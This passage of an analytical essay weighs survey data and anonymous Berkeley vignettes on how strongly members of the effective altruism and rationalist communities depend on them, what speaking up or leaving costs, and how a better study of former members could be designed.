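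The Bay Area is different. One visitor who had stayed there for up to six weeks at a time recalled that at almost every social event, more than a quarter of the guests worked in the visitor's office, and at any given moment more than a quarter were talking about AI or effective altruism. This had not happened when the visitor did similar work in Boston, Oxford and Washington. However, the visitor had gone to Berkeley specifically to work, and would probably have tried to keep some time free of both subjects if living there permanently. None of the surveys shows how many people in Berkeley get their home, income and friends all from the community. The LessWrong census, for example, records that 19 per cent of respondents lived with roommates, but not whether the roommates were rationalists.

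Deeper involvement seems to affect people more, for better and for worse. In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, 37 per cent said contact with the movement had improved their mental health and 14 per cent said contact had harmed it. Highly engaged members were twice as likely as less engaged ones to report harm, at 18 per cent, but they were also more likely to report a benefit. This fits Elizabeth Van Nostrand's comment to Brennan that people have very different experiences of the same group. The figures rely on people's own judgement of the cause, and those whose health collapsed are unlikely to have answered the movement's survey.

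This bias affects figures on leaving the most. About 86 per cent of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in three years, and fewer than 5 per cent thought it unlikely. These are the intentions of people who had stayed long enough to answer, and they don't measure how many others had already left. The LessWrong census had 3,083 respondents in 2016 and 279 in 2024, but this drop doesn't measure departures either, partly because the organiser had done less to publicise the 2024 census than the previous year's.

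Satisfaction ratings give a small clue about why members stay or leave. Effective altruists who joined in 2024 rated their satisfaction with the community at 7.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.3 for those who joined before 2010. Some veterans evidently stay despite being less content, perhaps out of loyalty to the cause or because their friends and careers are there. If unhappy members simply left, the remaining veterans ought to be among the happiest. Members who gave AI a high priority were also more satisfied than those whose top priority was global poverty, which fits Gleiberman's account of people drifting away as the emphasis changed.

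The evidence on belonging favours Chivers's picture of concentric circles. Gleiberman's student with a movement scholarship and Sun's researchers in San Francisco are real, but they aren't typical members. Critics who describe total belonging are describing the centre, and surveys of the whole community are weak evidence against their account of it.

Following a whole cohort would be far more informative. A researcher could enrol everyone who started an introductory course or moved to Berkeley for an AI safety programme in the same year. Each person would report their friends, housing, income and beliefs at the start and every year for five years, whether or not they stayed involved. The study would also need a comparison group of young people who had moved to the Bay Area for ordinary technology jobs, because high rents and long working hours cut them off from old friends too.

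### What it costs to speak up or leave

"Sarah", the volunteer who left effective altruism in London, did not give up a job or a home. The best evidence about people with more to lose is a set of 23 anonymous vignettes from Berkeley. The person who collected them visited in February 2023 after a friend mentioned "corrupting forces" in the Bay Area, formally interviewed fewer than ten people and talked more casually with about thirty. Most were involved in AI alignment. The vignettes draw on the experiences of about ten of these people and use pseudonyms taken mostly from Shakespeare.

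Several of these people kept quiet to protect their careers. "Thurio" had left an AI organisation whose management he considered terrible, but when people asked, he said only that its leadership was a little weak. He doubted that he could find equally useful work outside effective altruism, and he thought the alignment field was too small to make enemies in. "Taurus" didn't tell friends at Anthropic about his doubts over an investment from Google, partly because he might apply for a job at Anthropic himself.

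"Fang" wanted to ask whether effective altruism was harmful, but most of his friends and colleagues belonged to it, and he feared they would lose interest in him if he left to do something else. He had noticed himself avoiding the question and was trying to make friends elsewhere so he could think about it more clearly. Nobody had threatened him, but his is the clearest case in the evidence of belonging making it harder for someone to question a belief.

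Access to opportunities could be just as informal. "Valentine" heard about an after-hours office party only because he ran into an established professional who took a liking to him. At the party he met several prominent alignment researchers, who gave him ideas for his work. He compared the experience to unlocking a new stage in a computer game. A newcomer like him has good reason to stay on friendly terms with people who might invite him again.

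The most alarming vignette comes from "Aaron", who used to run a local effective altruism group. He said he steered apparently open discussions towards conclusions fixed in advance, and pressed members to support views he didn't fully understand himself. But by publication he no longer endorsed this account. Months after the interviews, the collector asked everyone whether they still stood by what they had said. They no longer endorsed 3 of the 23 vignettes, and endorsed 6 less strongly, 11 as strongly as before and 3 more strongly. Few journalists check back with their sources like this, and the answers suggest that a complaint a visitor writes down may reflect a passing mood.

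The collector says they are unsure how representative the vignettes are, having included some experiences because they seemed typical and others because they were surprising. The questions also invited complaints, since one asked about a time when the person found it hard to voice an opinion and another asked what made them feel alienated. Junior lawyers or doctoral students asked the same questions would probably also describe hiding ignorance and flattering useful people.

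In the LessWrong census, by contrast, 86 per cent of about 200 people said they were at least somewhat comfortable speaking the truth against social pressure. The census organiser didn't believe the figure. People who like to think of themselves as independent are poor judges of how often they stay silent, and the question wasn't specifically about disagreeing with other rationalists.

Contracts are a more formal constraint. *Big Picture AI Safety* notes that safety researchers at the leading AI companies face legal limits on what they can say about their employers, in some cases for life. Three of its interviewees thought the community was too close to those companies, and Adam Gleave wanted more independent researchers, for example in universities. An agreement to keep quiet fits the charge of control better than anything in the vignettes, though the power belongs to an employer, and other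 industries use such agreements too.

None of this supports the claim that a leader or inner circle controls the movement. The evidence fits better with Brennan's view that ordinary social pressure is widespread and serious coercion occurs in particular groups. It also gives some support to Sun's argument that a salary from an AI company limits what a person can credibly say. But the surveys measure satisfaction and intentions, and the vignettes come mostly from people who were still involved, so neither is well suited to finding coercion.

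The best way to look for pressure to stay would be to interview a random sample of people who have left. Researchers with no ties to the community could draw names from old lists of employees, grant recipients and workshop participants, and ask each person what they lost by leaving and whether anyone had tried to stop them. If 20 people in a sample of 200 reported serious pressure, the true share among all leavers would probably be between about 6 and 15 per cent. Abuse concentrated in a few small groups would be harder to detect. If 1 in 100 leavers had belonged to such a group, a sample of 200 would have about a 13 per cent chance of including none of them, so the researchers would also need to seek out former residents of group houses and former staff of the smallest organisations.
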